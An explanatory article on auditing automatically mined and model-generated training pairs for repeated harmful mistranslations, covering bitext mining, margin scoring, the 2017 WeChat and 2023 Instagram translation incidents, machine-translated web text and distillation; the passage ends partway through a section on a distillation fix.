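# Auditing automatically mined training pairs for systematic harmful correspondences

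## Training pairs collected by machine, and errors that repeat

A training pair is an input and the output that developers want a model to produce for it, such as a sentence and its translation or a question and its answer. Models learn to translate from very large collections of these pairs, and they learn much of how to follow instructions the same way. Software now assembles many of these collections by matching sentences across websites or by having a model write one or both sides of each pair. People read at most a small fraction of the result. An audit looks for wrong pairs that recur often enough for a model to learn them as a rule, especially pairs that demean people, such as a neutral phrase for a Black person repeatedly matched with a slur.

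Translation is the clearest example. Translation systems are trained on a parallel corpus, or bitext, a collection of sentence pairs in which each sentence should translate the other. Explaining why an older generation of its translation software made odd mistakes, Microsoft said that training required millions of sentences for each pair of languages. Most languages don't have that many translated sentences available, so developers use bitext mining, the automatic search for likely translation pairs in large amounts of web text.

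Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, describe the procedure behind a Meta system that covers more than 1,600 languages. Their software splits web pages into sentences, labels each sentence's language, and converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences of similar meaning in any language. For each sentence, it then retrieves the three nearest candidates in the other language, which need not come from related pages. It keeps the candidates that pass a threshold, commonly one set on the margin score, which compares the similarity of two sentences with their similarity to other neighbours. Suppose a hotel's German page contains "Das Frühstück beginnt um acht Uhr" and a travel blog contains "Breakfast starts at eight". The software pairs them, although neither writer was translating the other.

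Synthetic instruction and answer pairs come from a model that writes the request, the reply or both. In an invented example, the instruction is "Write a short biography of a blind software engineer" and the answer begins "Despite her blindness, Ana...". One such answer is a matter of taste, but if the model opens every biography of a disabled person with "despite", the pattern is systematic. Synthetic translation pairs come from back-translation, in which a system translates genuine target-language text into the source language and the machine-made sentence becomes the input. Alastruey and colleagues rely on this for languages whose only parallel text is the Bible, or that lack even that.

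In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, often a larger one. For machine translation, the teacher translates a set of sentences, and its translations become the student's targets, including any that are wrong. One of the models in Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt's *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) turned a German sentence about the production of 30 million pizzas into a repetitive English sentence about the United States. If that model were the teacher, the student would be trained on this mismatched pair.

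### Random noise and systematic correspondences

Bad pairs are common in web data. *How to Learn in a Noisy World?* (2024) cites an analysis of one raw web corpus, ParaCrawl, in which 77% of the sampled pairs were flawed. Half of those were misaligned, with two sentences that differed in meaning. Models trained on web data still translate tolerably, which suggests that the number of errors is a poor guide to the damage. The damage depends a good deal on whether the same errors repeat.

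Random noise consists of errors that differ from pair to pair. A systematic correspondence is an error that repeats, with the same input meeting the same wrong output over and over. The reason for the difference is close to arithmetic. Standard training pushes up the probability of the output in each pair, so for an input x that occurs many times, the best fit to the data is the relative frequency of each output y:

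p(y | x) = n(x, y) / n(x)

where n counts pairs. (Real models also generalise across similar inputs, so this is only an approximation.) Take some invented numbers. A neutral phrase for a group occurs in 1,000 pairs, 700 of them correct and 300 wrong. If the 300 wrong renderings all differ, each has a probability of 0.1% against 70% for the right one, and a system that picks the likeliest output will never show them. If all 300 are the same slur, the slur has 30%. That still loses overall. But suppose 350 of the 1,000 sentences also contain a word like "late" or "lazy", and 250 of the slurs sit in those. In such sentences the slur now has 71%, and it wins. Elsewhere it has under 8%, and a casual test with a friendly sentence finds nothing wrong.

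To isolate the effect of repetition, Raunak and colleagues trained small German–English models on 160,000 sentence pairs plus 21,000 deliberately wrong ones, about 12% of the mixture. For one model, the wrong pairs were 21,000 different German sentences, each with its own unrelated English sentence. For another, they were 1,000 copies each of only 21 wrong pairs. The researchers then scored the models' translations of an ordinary test set and of the 21 German sentences from the repeated pairs. They used BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation's word sequences overlap with a reference text. They scored the translations of the 21 sentences twice, once against the wrong English and once against the correct English.

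| Wrong pairs in the training data | Ordinary test set | 21 sentences, against the wrong English | 21 sentences, against the correct English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | 0.54 | 20.59 |
| 21,000 different pairs | 33.75 | 0.48 | 12.90 |
| 21 pairs, 1,000 copies each | 33.89 | 100.00 | 0.39 |

The model with the repeated pairs reproduced every wrong translation word for word, yet it scored slightly higher than the clean model on the ordinary test. A developer who watched only that score would have shipped it. The one-off errors lowered the second model's score on the 21 sentences by more than a third, and a third of its outputs there were badly inadequate, but the model did not learn any particular falsehood from them.

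A third arrangement is closer to what goes wrong in mined data. Raunak and colleagues took 21 English sentences and attached each to 1,000 different, unrelated German ones, so that only the output repeated. For 8 of the 21 test inputs, none of which had been in the training data, the model answered with an exact copy of an English training sentence. (In the English-to-German direction it did so for 2 of 21.)

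The models were small and the errors were crude. Whole sentences repeated in 1,000 identical copies are easy to catch because any deduplication routine removes them. A wrong match for a short phrase is harder to catch because it can recur in otherwise unrelated sentences, and a duplicate filter won't flag those pairs.

### Harmful correspondences, added toxicity and faithful translation

A harmful correspondence is a wrong match that recurs in the training pairs and demeans or misrepresents a group or person. It usually involves an identity term, which is a word or phrase that names a group, for example by nationality, religion, disability or sexual orientation.

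Researchers mostly measure toxicity in a system's translations rather than in its training pairs. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) define added toxicity as toxicity in a translation that is absent from the source sentence. In their tests, it affected between 0% and 5% of translations, depending on the language. They propose that it arises in two ways. In a mistranslation, a toxic word replaces a harmless one, as when their system translated the English "gangly" as a Catalan term of abuse. In a hallucination, the toxic word has no counterpart in the source, as when "I love being chubby" came out in French with a vulgar noun added. The distinction is useful to an auditor, who can trace a mistranslation by searching for training pairs that contain both words but may find no such pair for a hallucination.

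Added toxicity is a property of a model's outputs and a harmful correspondence is a property of its data, so either can occur without the other. A model can add an insult that it did not learn from any training pair. A correspondence can also do harm without containing any word that a toxicity detector would flag, as with the "despite" biographies. Costa-jussà and colleagues detect toxicity with wordlists that include profanities, common insults, hate-speech terms and sexual vocabulary. "Terrorist" is an everyday word in news reports and does not fit neatly into any of those categories, yet it is an extremely harmful mistranslation of "Palestinian".

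Offensive text paired with a correct, equally offensive translation is not an error, because a faithful system has to translate a slur as a slur. Alastruey and colleagues use the term deleted toxicity for output that contains fewer toxic items than the source. They treat it as a serious error too, although in their experience users mind it less than added toxicity. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes how some moderation pipelines translate foreign text into English and run an English toxicity classifier on the result. Abuse that the translation softens may therefore escape moderation. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) presents a procedure, with people checking the work, to keep harmful expressions intact when translating Singapore's colloquial English into Chinese, Malay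 and Tamil.

An auditor can't tell whether a slur in the corpus is a translation error without checking the other side of the pair. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper on Meta's earlier 200-language system, therefore proposes a filter on toxicity imbalance, a difference between the numbers of toxic items on the two sides. Removing every pair that contains a toxic word would leave a model with no examples of how to translate abuse faithfully.

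### WeChat in 2017 and Instagram in 2023

In October 2017, Ann James, a Black American theatre director in Shanghai, used WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, to translate a colleague's Chinese message. The message said that the *hei laowai* (a neutral phrase for a Black foreigner) was late. Sixth Tone's *WeChat Apologizes for Translating 'Black Foreigner' as N-Word* reports that the app translated the phrase as the slur.

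The error was intermittent. The local magazine That's tested the phrase in various sentences and reported in *WeChat in Racism Storm, Translates 'Black Foreigner' into N-Word* (2017) that the app produced "foreigner" or "black foreigner" in some cases and the slur in others, particularly next to a negative adjective. The BBC's *WeChat translates 'black foreigner' into racial slur* (2017) noted that a birthday wish was translated without the slur, while sentences with "late" or "lazy" produced it. The magazine also noticed that the app usually credited Microsoft Translator for the neutral versions but gave no credit for the offensive ones. Microsoft's own services translated the same phrases neutrally.

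WeChat apologised and told Sixth Tone, "After receiving users' feedback, we immediately fixed the problem." It confirmed that the feature used neural machine translation, in which a network is trained on example translations. Gizmodo's *China's Most Popular App Apologizes After Translating 'Black Foreigner' as the N-Word* (2017) noted that the apology came with no further explanation. When the feature was tested for The Guardian's *China's WeChat app translates 'black foreigner' to N-word* (2017), the slur no longer appeared. WeChat did not publish the training data or say whether it had changed the data, the model or just a list of forbidden words.

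Six years later, in October 2023, an Instagram user showed that the app's translation button turned a profile containing the word "Palestinian", the Palestinian flag emoji and the Arabic for "praise be to God" into "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". 404 Media reported that the button translated the Arabic phrase alone as "Thank God". After the user posted a video about the error, the output changed but still contained "terrorists". A letter to Meta from US Senator Warren's office, dated 14 December 2023, records both mistranslations.

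Meta, which owns Instagram, apologised for a problem that "briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations in some of our products". Six days later, 404 Media complained in *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box* that Meta had still not explained the cause. The company would not say which model translated the profiles or what that model was trained on. Martin's *Instagram Egregiously Mistranslates Palestinian User Bios, Inserting Word "Terrorist"* likewise found no details from the company.

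The claim that the training data caused either failure is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. Gabriel Nicholas, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told 404 Media that such an association does not come "out of thin air" and must have been somewhere in the training data. He and his colleague Aliya Bhatia also stressed that they could not be certain. Even if the data was the cause, the translation pairs may not have been, because English text that links Palestinians with terrorism might supply the association without any translation attached. Nicholas left open whether the fault lay in the English data, the Arabic data or somewhere else, and pointed out that the right remedy depends on the answer.

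A single bad dictionary entry at WeChat should have affected the birthday wish as well, so the system seems to have learned the error from many examples. Those could have been wrong pairs or English text in which the slur often appears near "lazy". On Instagram, nothing in the profile corresponds to "are fighting for their freedom". That resembles the behavior of Raunak and colleagues' models, which produced a stock sentence from training when given new inputs, but without the data, people outside Meta have no evidence beyond this resemblance.

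In January 2020, Facebook's Burmese–English translation turned the name of China's leader, Xi Jinping, into a vulgarity. The company said the name was missing from its Burmese data, so the system guessed (DispatchLIVE, 2020). Similar Burmese words beginning with "xi" and "shi" gave the same result. If Facebook's explanation is right, searching the corpus for the offensive match might have found nothing, because the error came from missing data.

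### The order of an audit

James, That's and the Instagram user could only test the finished product. A developer who holds the data can start earlier, and the order of the work matters:

1. **Record origins.** For each pair, note the website, mining run or teacher model it came from, and what processing followed. This is hard to reconstruct afterwards, and without it a bad match leads nowhere.
2. **Read a sample.** People who know both languages read a few hundred or a few thousand pairs and learn what the errors look like. They will probably miss the rare ones. If a harmful match sits in 300 pairs out of 100 million (invented numbers again), a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.3% chance of containing even one.
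3. **Search the whole corpus.** Software goes through every pair with an identity term on one side and counts what recurs on the other.
4. **Test the model.** Testers put the same identity terms into friendly, neutral and hostile sentences, since a birthday wish alone would have cleared WeChat. This step can also expose gaps and hallucinations that no search of the pairs will turn up.
5. **Filter and retrain.** Deleting pairs does nothing to a model that has already learned from them. The developer has to train again on the filtered corpus and repeat the tests from step 4, including some with offensive source text, to check that the new model still translates it faithfully.

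## How web mining pairs the wrong sentences

Mining software tends to fail at the same few steps, so knowing how it works helps an auditor guess which wrong matches will repeat. For *CCMatrix* (2019), Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues extracted 4.5 billion sentence pairs from web text in 38 languages. Alastruey and colleagues' 2026 system covers far more languages but follows the same basic method.

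### From crawled pages to candidate pairs

The text came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that takes a snapshot of part of the public web about once a month. Up to 70% of a raw snapshot is duplicate text. The software therefore began by deleting repeated paragraphs, which also got rid of menus and cookie warnings. A program called fastText then labelled the language of each document from short runs of characters. A language model trained on Wikipedia scored how predictable each document was, and the software dropped the unpredictable ones. (This probably costs the corpus a good deal of slang, including faithful translations of abuse.)

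The researchers then split the text into sentences. Splitting depends on rules for punctuation and abbreviations, which not every language has, so they applied Spanish rules to Galician and used English rules where they had none for a similar language. The software then labelled the language again, this time for each sentence. It removed duplicates and sentences that were in the wrong language or longer than 500 characters, which left 32.7 billion sentences, 8.7 billion of them English.

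An encoder called LASER, which receives no label for the language of its input, converted each sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers. For each sentence, the software searched the other language for the 16 nearest sentences, calculated a margin score for these candidates and kept pairs that scored above 1.06. For Japanese and Russian alone, comparing every possible pair of sentences would take nearly 9 billion billion comparisons, so the search runs on heavily compressed vectors. It can therefore miss the true nearest neighbour, and a next-best sentence may take its place.

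The researchers confirmed the threshold of 1.06 by training Hungarian–Danish translation systems on data mined at several thresholds and comparing their BLEU scores. This is a sensible way to get good translations on average. But the repeated errors that Raunak and colleagues studied did not lower BLEU on ordinary text, so a threshold tuned this way gives no particular protection against them.

### The margin score

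The usual measure of closeness between two vectors is cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when they point in the same direction. Keeping every pair above a fixed cosine does not reliably separate correct translations from wrong ones, as Artetxe and Schwenk (2018) show in *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings*. One of their French sentences lists farm products: tea, rice, sugar, tobacco, camphor, fruit and silk. Its nearest English neighbour lists wheat, sugar beets, potatoes and cotton, and the cosine is 0.818. Another French sentence has a correct English translation at only 0.737, so any cutoff low enough to admit the correct pair also admits the wrong one.

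The runners-up tell the two cases apart. The crop list has three more English crop lists right behind the first, at 0.817, 0.814 and 0.808. Behind the correct translation, the next candidate is at 0.499. The margin score uses this gap:

margin(x, y) = cos(x, y) / [(a(x) + a(y)) / 2]

Here a(x) is the average cosine between sentence x and its k nearest neighbours in the other language, and a(y) is the same average for sentence y. Counting only the French sentences' four neighbours, the crop pair gets 1.00 and the correct pair gets 1.33. On a standard English–German mining test, replacing the plain cosine with this ratio raised F1 from 77.0 to 94.8. (F1 combines the share of extracted pairs that are right with the share of right pairs that the software finds.)

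In an invented example, two sentences have a cosine of 0.80 with each other, and their cosines with their neighbours average 0.72. The margin is 0.80 / 0.72 = 1.11, so the pair passes CCMatrix's threshold of 1.06. If the neighbour average were 0.78 instead, the margin would be 0.80 / 0.78 = 1.03 and the pair would fail, even though the two sentences are just as similar to each other as before.

A relative score like this can also reject good pairs. *WikiMatrix* (Schwenk, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a French sentence meaning "this is a very big house" and its perfect German translation. If English, Hungarian and Indonesian versions of the sentence are mixed into the German text, they are just as close to the French one, and the German translation no longer stands out. The pipeline therefore checks the language of every sentence before the search. Common sentences with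 many valid paraphrases have the same problem, and CCMatrix raised k from 4 to 16 to reduce it.

### Matching pages first, or comparing everything

CCMatrix compares every sentence in one language with every sentence in the other, an approach its developers call global mining. Local mining instead matches whole documents first, then looks for sentence pairs only within the matched documents.

*CCAligned* (El-Kishky, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2019) matched web pages by their addresses. It treated two pages as translations of each other if their addresses were identical after removing language codes such as "en-gb" and "zh-cn", and if fastText's language detection matched those codes. This produced 392 million page pairs. Human judges checked 180 of them and accepted 84.4%, or 94.5% after a second look at partial translations and at pages that had changed since the crawl. In a fifth of the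 first-round rejections, one page was a much shorter version of the other, and in a tenth, the site had translated only titles and other boilerplate. Such page pairs leave many sentences without a true counterpart, but the sentence matcher may still pair them with other sentences.

ParaCrawl, a European project, also starts from documents. Its software aligns the segments inside them using a bilingual dictionary or an existing translation system, and a separate program then removes noisy pairs.

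WikiMatrix used global mining, which searches all of Wikipedia for matches, although Wikipedia links each article to its counterparts in other languages. Its developers reasoned that a translation is more likely to be in the linked article than anywhere else. But one article contains few similar sentences for the margin score to compare, and they expected local mining, which searches only linked articles, to fill the corpus with pairs like "NAME was born on DATE in CITY". They expected global mining to remove many short sentences that differ only in a name, but with a higher risk of misalignment. They left a comparison of the two methods to future work.

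*Mobilizing the Archive* (2026) compares local and global mining on an extremely low-resource language paired with English. Local mining reached an F1 of 0.13 and global mining 0.06, where 1 is perfect. Neither result is usable, and for a language with so few resources, the choice of method matters less than the quality of the encoder.

### Same form, different facts

In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to read samples from five web corpora. Among the supposed translations, they found many pairs that share a form but state different facts. Such pairs were common in WikiMatrix, where about two-thirds of the sampled pairs were misaligned, with each language weighted equally.

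| English sentence | What its mined partner means | Partner's language |
|---|---|---|
| The prime minister of the UK is Boris Johnson. | The prime minister of the Netherlands is Mark Rutte. | Dutch |
| 24 March 2018 | 14 November 2018 | Portuguese |
| The current local time in Sarasota is 89 minutes. | The local time in Miami is 86 minutes. | Norwegian (Nynorsk) |
| In 1932 the highway was extended north to LA. | The highway near Inglstod was completed in 1938. | Bavarian |

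One vector represents the whole sentence, and sentences that share a topic and grammar get similar vectors. Replacing one name with another changes the vector only slightly, and whether that change prevents a bad pair depends on the rest of the text.

Suppose the Dutch text contains no sentence about the British prime minister. The Rutte sentence may be the closest one available, at a cosine of 0.80, followed by three weaker matches at 0.70, 0.69 and 0.69. (These numbers are invented too.) The four average 0.72, and if the Dutch sentence's English neighbours average the same, the pair scores 1.11 and enters the corpus. If the Dutch text also has sentences about the prime ministers of Belgium, Denmark and Norway, at 0.78, 0.77 and 0.77, these replace the three weaker matches. If the averages on both sides rise to 0.78, the score drops to 1.03 and the software rejects the pair. The English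 sentence has no translation in either case. Wrong pairs should therefore enter the corpus most easily in languages with little text online, and Kreutzer and colleagues found that smaller corpora tended to be worse.

The usual test of an encoder does not detect this. Developers take a set of human translations and count how often a sentence's nearest neighbour is something other than its translation. Because the sentences in the set are about different things, many encoders make almost no errors. Chen, Heffernan and colleagues (2023), in *xSIM++*, made the test harder by adding decoys, which were copies of the English sentences with names replaced, numbers changed, or the meaning reversed, for example by turning "in good shape" into "in bad shape". They made about 43,000 decoys from 997 sentences. They then ran 110 mining jobs and trained a translation system on each result. The test with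 decoys correctly predicted which of two encoders would lead to the better system in 72% of comparisons, compared with 35% for the ordinary test.

Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual SONAR*, report both tests for several encoders on the same 80 languages. With the decoys, the error rate rose from 1.1% to 16.6% for LaBSE, an older encoder; from 0.2% to 9.9% for SONAR, the predecessor of their own model; and from 0.1% to 3.0% for the new OmniSONAR. Over 201 languages, OmniSONAR's error rate with decoys is 6.1%. OmniSONAR is trained partly to tell true translations from slightly altered ones, which helps, but adding a decoder that has to reconstruct the translation from the vector helped more.

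Encoders have improved a lot since CCMatrix, and an auditor should expect fewer swapped names in a corpus mined with a recent encoder. Real mining is harder than the test in one respect, because the test always includes the right translation among the candidates and the web often doesn't. The decoys also don't change words for groups of people, so these error rates don't measure how often an encoder misses a slur that replaces a neutral group name. Encoders probably have the same weakness there, because that replacement changes about as little of a sentence as replacing "good" with "bad".

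### How a wrong match comes to repeat

Most swapped facts are probably random noise, with London matched to Amsterdam in one pair and to Brussels in the next. The dangerous errors occur when something about the web or the pipeline makes many pairs wrong in the same way.

Templates are the simplest case. A website that fills a fixed sentence with values from a database, as the local-time pages for Sarasota and Miami seem to do, can produce thousands of sentences that differ only in a name and a number. Sentence deduplication keeps them because no two are identical, so a bad word choice in one language's template recurs on every page that uses it. Bots do this on a large scale. One bot wrote most of the Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, which still had 17.9 million sentences after filtering. Those sentences did little damage in WikiMatrix because the software found very few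 matches for them. The same bot also wrote articles in Swedish, where the mining seems to have worked better.

Wikipedia also shows the difference between comparable and parallel text. Editors in two languages often write about the same subject independently, or translate an article and then revise the two versions separately. The articles share a topic, but many of their sentences have no translation in the other language. Suppose English articles about a minority mostly describe where its members live and work, while articles in another language mostly describe crime. English sentences about members living in a city may then find their closest matches in sentences about members' crimes there. This is a conjecture based on how the score works. Kreutzer and colleagues' volunteers marked pairs as wrong translations without recording whether the error involved a group, so their audit can't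 confirm it or rule it out.

Offensive words are often missing from one side of a mined pair. A translator may turn an insult into "that guy", and everything else in the two sentences still corresponds, so the pair can easily pass the threshold. Mined pairs also have no direction. WikiMatrix contains the same pairs whether the software starts from French or from German, and a developer can train on them both ways. A pair with a softened translation therefore trains a model to delete an insult in one direction and to add one in the other.

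Blocklists can have a similar effect even when nobody has softened the text. mC4, a collection of web text in 101 languages, excludes pages that contain words from a list of bad words. If such a list covers English better than another language, the filter may remove English pages that contain a slur but keep their counterparts in the other language. A miner would then have only milder English sentences to pair with those counterparts.

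Language identification also creates systematic errors. Kreutzer and colleagues found that much of the "Shona" text in mC4 is really Kinyarwanda and much of the "Hawaiian" is Twi, a language of Ghana. More often, the software confuses a small language with a larger related one. LASER doesn't use language labels, so it can still match a sentence in the wrong language to a correct English translation, and the pair goes into the wrong corpus. If a word is the ordinary name for a group in one language and an insult in a neighbouring one, correct pairs from the first language create a harmful correspondence in the second language's corpus. These pairs are also consistent with each other, which makes the correspondence easy to learn.

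The pipeline can add repetition too. For most language pairs, CCMatrix's software searched in both directions and used each sentence only once. With 8.7 billion English sentences, this took too much computation, so for English it searched only from the other language into English. A one-way search can pair the same bland English sentence with many different German ones, and this kind of pairing caused the stock answers in Raunak and colleagues' models.

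### Pages that translation software wrote

Machine-translated pages may repeat errors more efficiently than any other source, because a translation system tends to make the same mistake on every site that uses it. If website owners had translated their Chinese pages into English with a system that had WeChat's 2017 fault, mining software would later have paired the originals with the translations, given the pairs high scores, and passed the slur on to the next model.

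Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, estimated how common machine-translated pages were by counting how many languages each sentence appeared in, rather than trying to recognise the pages one at a time. Starting from a 90-language version of CCMatrix, they went through the pairs from the highest margin score to the lowest and merged pairs that shared a sentence, so that "hello"/"hola" and "hello"/"olá" became one group of three. This produced 2.2 billion groups containing 6.4 billion sentences, 57.1% of which belonged to groups of three or more languages. Sentences in the ten languages with the most text appeared in an average of 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 for the ten with the least.

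They then scored a million translations in each of eight language directions with a quality estimation model, which rates a translation without a human reference. Sentences that existed in only two languages averaged 74.5, and sentences in eight or more averaged 68.3. The researchers concluded that machines had produced most of the highly parallel text. They also looked up a sample of English sentences that existed in many languages and found that most came from low-effort articles, such as one offering six tips for new boat owners. Someone had apparently written these articles in English and translated them in bulk to earn advertising money.

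Low quality is only indirect evidence of machine translation. It is consistent, though, with what ParaCrawl's developers told Thompson and colleagues, which is that in small languages supported by popular translation systems, simple rules to filter out the output of common translation plug-ins remove most of the pairs ParaCrawl collects. The 57.1% is a share of the sentences for which mining had found a translation, not of all sentences, and only 9.4% of the English sentences had one.

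A smaller result may be more troubling for an auditor. On a set of professional test translations, LASER's cosine similarity between a sentence and its translation averaged 2.8 percentage points higher for machine output than for human work. The researchers attribute this to LASER's origins in a small translation model. Whatever the cause, ranking pairs with LASER favors machine translations, including those that contain the machine's habitual mistakes.

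These numbers are out of date. They come from crawls made between December 2017 and February 2020, before chatbots were common, and much of the translation software behind those pages was worse than today's. In 2024, Thompson and colleagues knew of no newer public corpus that would allow the same analysis. Pew Research Center has since sampled 490,000 English pages from crawls up to July 2026 to measure how much of the web AI wrote, but an English sample can't be used to measure how much of the text in Swahili or Afrikaans is machine translation.

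Recognising machine translation directly is hard. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) tested whether three general-purpose models from 2025 could tell if a person or a machine had produced a given translation. Without examples to learn from, the models recognised 68–90% of the human translations but only 14–60% of the machine ones. Classifiers trained for the task did well on output from the translation systems they had trained on, but caught far less from unfamiliar systems. Longer passages were easier to classify. The general-purpose models caught poor translations more easily than good ones, so a fluent sentence with a single slur is likely to be among the hardest to find this way.

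## How synthetic and distilled pairs pass on a model's errors

Machine-translated web pages get into a mined corpus by accident. Developers also add machine-written text to training data on purpose when they use one model to write examples for training another. Errors from a single model tend to repeat more than independent errors from thousands of websites.

### How a model writes instruction pairs

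Self-Instruct, a method that Wang, Kordi and colleagues published in 2022, set the pattern for much of what followed. People wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and an example answer. Software showed eight instructions at a time to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which added new ones to the list. GPT-3 then wrote any input a task needed, and an answer. Simple rules removed instructions that were worded too much like existing ones or mentioned things a text model couldn't handle, such as images. The rest joined the pool that supplied later prompts, and the pool grew to about 52,000 instructions.

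These rules covered wording and duplicates, and none checked whether an answer was correct. When the developers reviewed 200 of the instructions with one example each, 92% described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. GPT-3 was much weaker than today's models, so the 58% figure is out of date, but the same rules would still pass a fluent wrong answer as readily as a right one.

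Newer pipelines have a second model check the answers. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one in which the model being improved writes a large bank of questions, many of them aimed at its known weaknesses, and answers each question several times. Software measures how much the answers differ in meaning and keeps the questions with moderate disagreement. A stronger outside model then verifies the answers.

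Verification should remove many plain mistakes, at least in mathematics and science, where Luo and colleagues tested it. But a biography has no answer key, and any type of error the verifier can't detect would affect every batch it checks. Agreement between a model's repeated answers can't replace verification. As the researchers point out, the answers may all agree because the question is easy or because the model is confidently wrong. A model that has firmly learned to call a group by a slur would pass a self-consistency test every time.

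### Why one model's mistake recurs

Suppose 10,000 people each write a short biography of a blind professional. Some will open with "despite her blindness", but most probably won't. If one model writes all 10,000 and gives that opening a probability of, say, 80%, about 8,000 biographies will open that way. All of them may if the software always picks the most likely wording.

In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) measured how uniform model-written answers are. They had twelve models from several developers answer the questions in Dolly, a set of about 15,000 questions with human-written answers. The models' answers were about three times as long as the human ones and overlapped more with each other. The human answers scored 89.2 for lexical diversity and the synthetic ones 79.6, where a higher score means less overlap.

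The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models on three versions of the data: answers from Llama alone, answers from a mixture of four models, and the human answers. They used the original Llama to measure the perplexity of each resulting model's output, which is lower when the text is more predictable. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, average perplexity was 1.30 before fine-tuning. Training on Llama's own answers narrowed the output, lowering perplexity to 1.26. Training on the mixture, which here came from small models, widened the output a little, raising perplexity to 1.38. Training on the human answers raised it to 2.68.

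Schaffelder and Gatt studied variety rather than correctness, so their results don't show that the answers were wrong. The results do suggest that mixing generators could dilute a mistake that only one of them makes. Mixing would do much less to reduce a stereotype that all four learned from the same web text.

Inherited weaknesses can also grow. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on accumulated synthetic data and estimated its mastery of separate skills in school mathematics. Skills that were already strong, such as solving problems about money, improved, while some weak ones, including algebra and scheduling, got worse. Their explanation is that a model left to write its own questions writes too many of the kind it can already answer. The same might happen with groups of people whom a model rarely writes about, but results on mathematics problems can't show whether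 it does.

### Training a small translator on a large one's output

Distillation in translation is usually sequence-level. The teacher translates every source sentence in its training corpus, and a smaller student learns from these translations instead of the original ones. The student takes less compute to run and is usually better than a model of the same size trained on the original pairs.

Distillation can remove scattered errors while making a repeated harmful one consistent, as the invented corpus of 1,000 sentences about a group shows. Of the 350 sentences with a word like "late" or "lazy", 250 had a slur in the translation, compared with 50 of the other 650. A teacher that has learned these frequencies and always outputs the most likely translation will write the slur for all of the 350 and none of the 650. The student's corpus then has 350 slurs instead of 300, and no correct translation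 of any sentence with a word like "late" or "lazy".

Both effects appear in real systems, although nobody has measured them there with slurs. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained models to translate between German and English, between Polish and English, and from French to German, using corpora of 12 to 48 million pairs. For each direction, they trained a large teacher on the original pairs and a smaller student on the teacher's translations. They also trained a baseline on the original pairs, with the same size and training time as the student, so any difference between student and baseline comes from the translations they learned from.

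They tested for several kinds of copying and failure. Exact replication means that a model reproduces a translation from the original corpus word for word. Extractive memorization is a stricter test, in which the model still produces the full translation after seeing at most 75% of the source sentence. One student, given the Polish for "Trinidad and Tobago team" without the words about football, answered "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". An oscillatory hallucination is a loop, such as a German translation that repeats "in der Regel" ("as a rule") over and over. A natural hallucination, in their terms, is a translation that the model gives for at least five different source sentences. The results for English to German were:

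| | Teacher | Student | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation quality (BLEU) | 33.11 | 32.49 | 30.15 |
| Exact replication, share of corpus | 12.75% | 11.12% | 10.65% |
| Extractive memorization, share of exact replications | 0.875% | 0.627% | 0.356% |
| Natural hallucinations | 0.699% | 0.648% | 0.559% |
| Oscillatory hallucinations | 0.012% | 0.021% | 0.014% |

On average across the five translation directions, the students replicated 3.4% more of the original corpus than the baselines. They also had 57% more extractive memorization, 31% more oscillatory hallucinations and 13.8% more natural hallucinations. These are relative increases in mostly rare events, and the increase in oscillatory hallucinations varied a lot by direction, with none from Polish to English. The increase in memorization is still odd, because the students had trained on only the 18.4% of original translations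 that their teachers happened to reproduce, while the baselines had trained on all of them.

The students also memorized the teachers' own wording, which made up 59% of the extractively memorized examples. One source sentence in the corpus ended with the web address of a business directory. Given the beginning, "Electrical industry in Dominican", the student completed the country's name and added the web address, while its teacher completed only the name. Completing familiar phrases is harmless with football teams, but it could produce something like Instagram's mistranslation if the familiar continuation of a nationality is "terrorists". This is speculation, because nobody outside Meta has seen how that system was trained.

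### What distillation cleans up, and a partial fix

Dankers and Raunak also sorted the original pairs by estimated quality. The worse a pair was, the less often any of the models reproduced it. On source sentences from low-quality pairs, the students translated better than both the baselines and the teachers. For example, one French sentence about a cheese called Pikauba was paired with a German sentence about the world's most expensive cheese, made from donkey milk. The teacher's translation left out the donkey milk but was still poor, scoring 0.47 for quality, while the student's scored 0.62. The students did better partly because small models have less capacity to memorize odd pairs, and partly because they learned from translations that the teacher had already cleaned up.

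The students also copied very little where the teacher had low confidence in its translation. This is reassuring about random noise but less so about systematic errors, because a teacher learns to produce a wrong match with confidence when it recurs hundreds of times. A fluent sentence with one slur in it may not get a low quality score either.

The proposed fix, Adaptive-SeqKD, briefly fine-tunes the teacher before it translates the corpus. The researchers picked 500,000 pairs from the original data that the teacher could reproduce almost exactly and with high confidence. Each pair had to score above 90 on chrF, which measures overlap in character sequences. They fine-tuned the teacher on these pairs for 200 steps and then distilled as usual.

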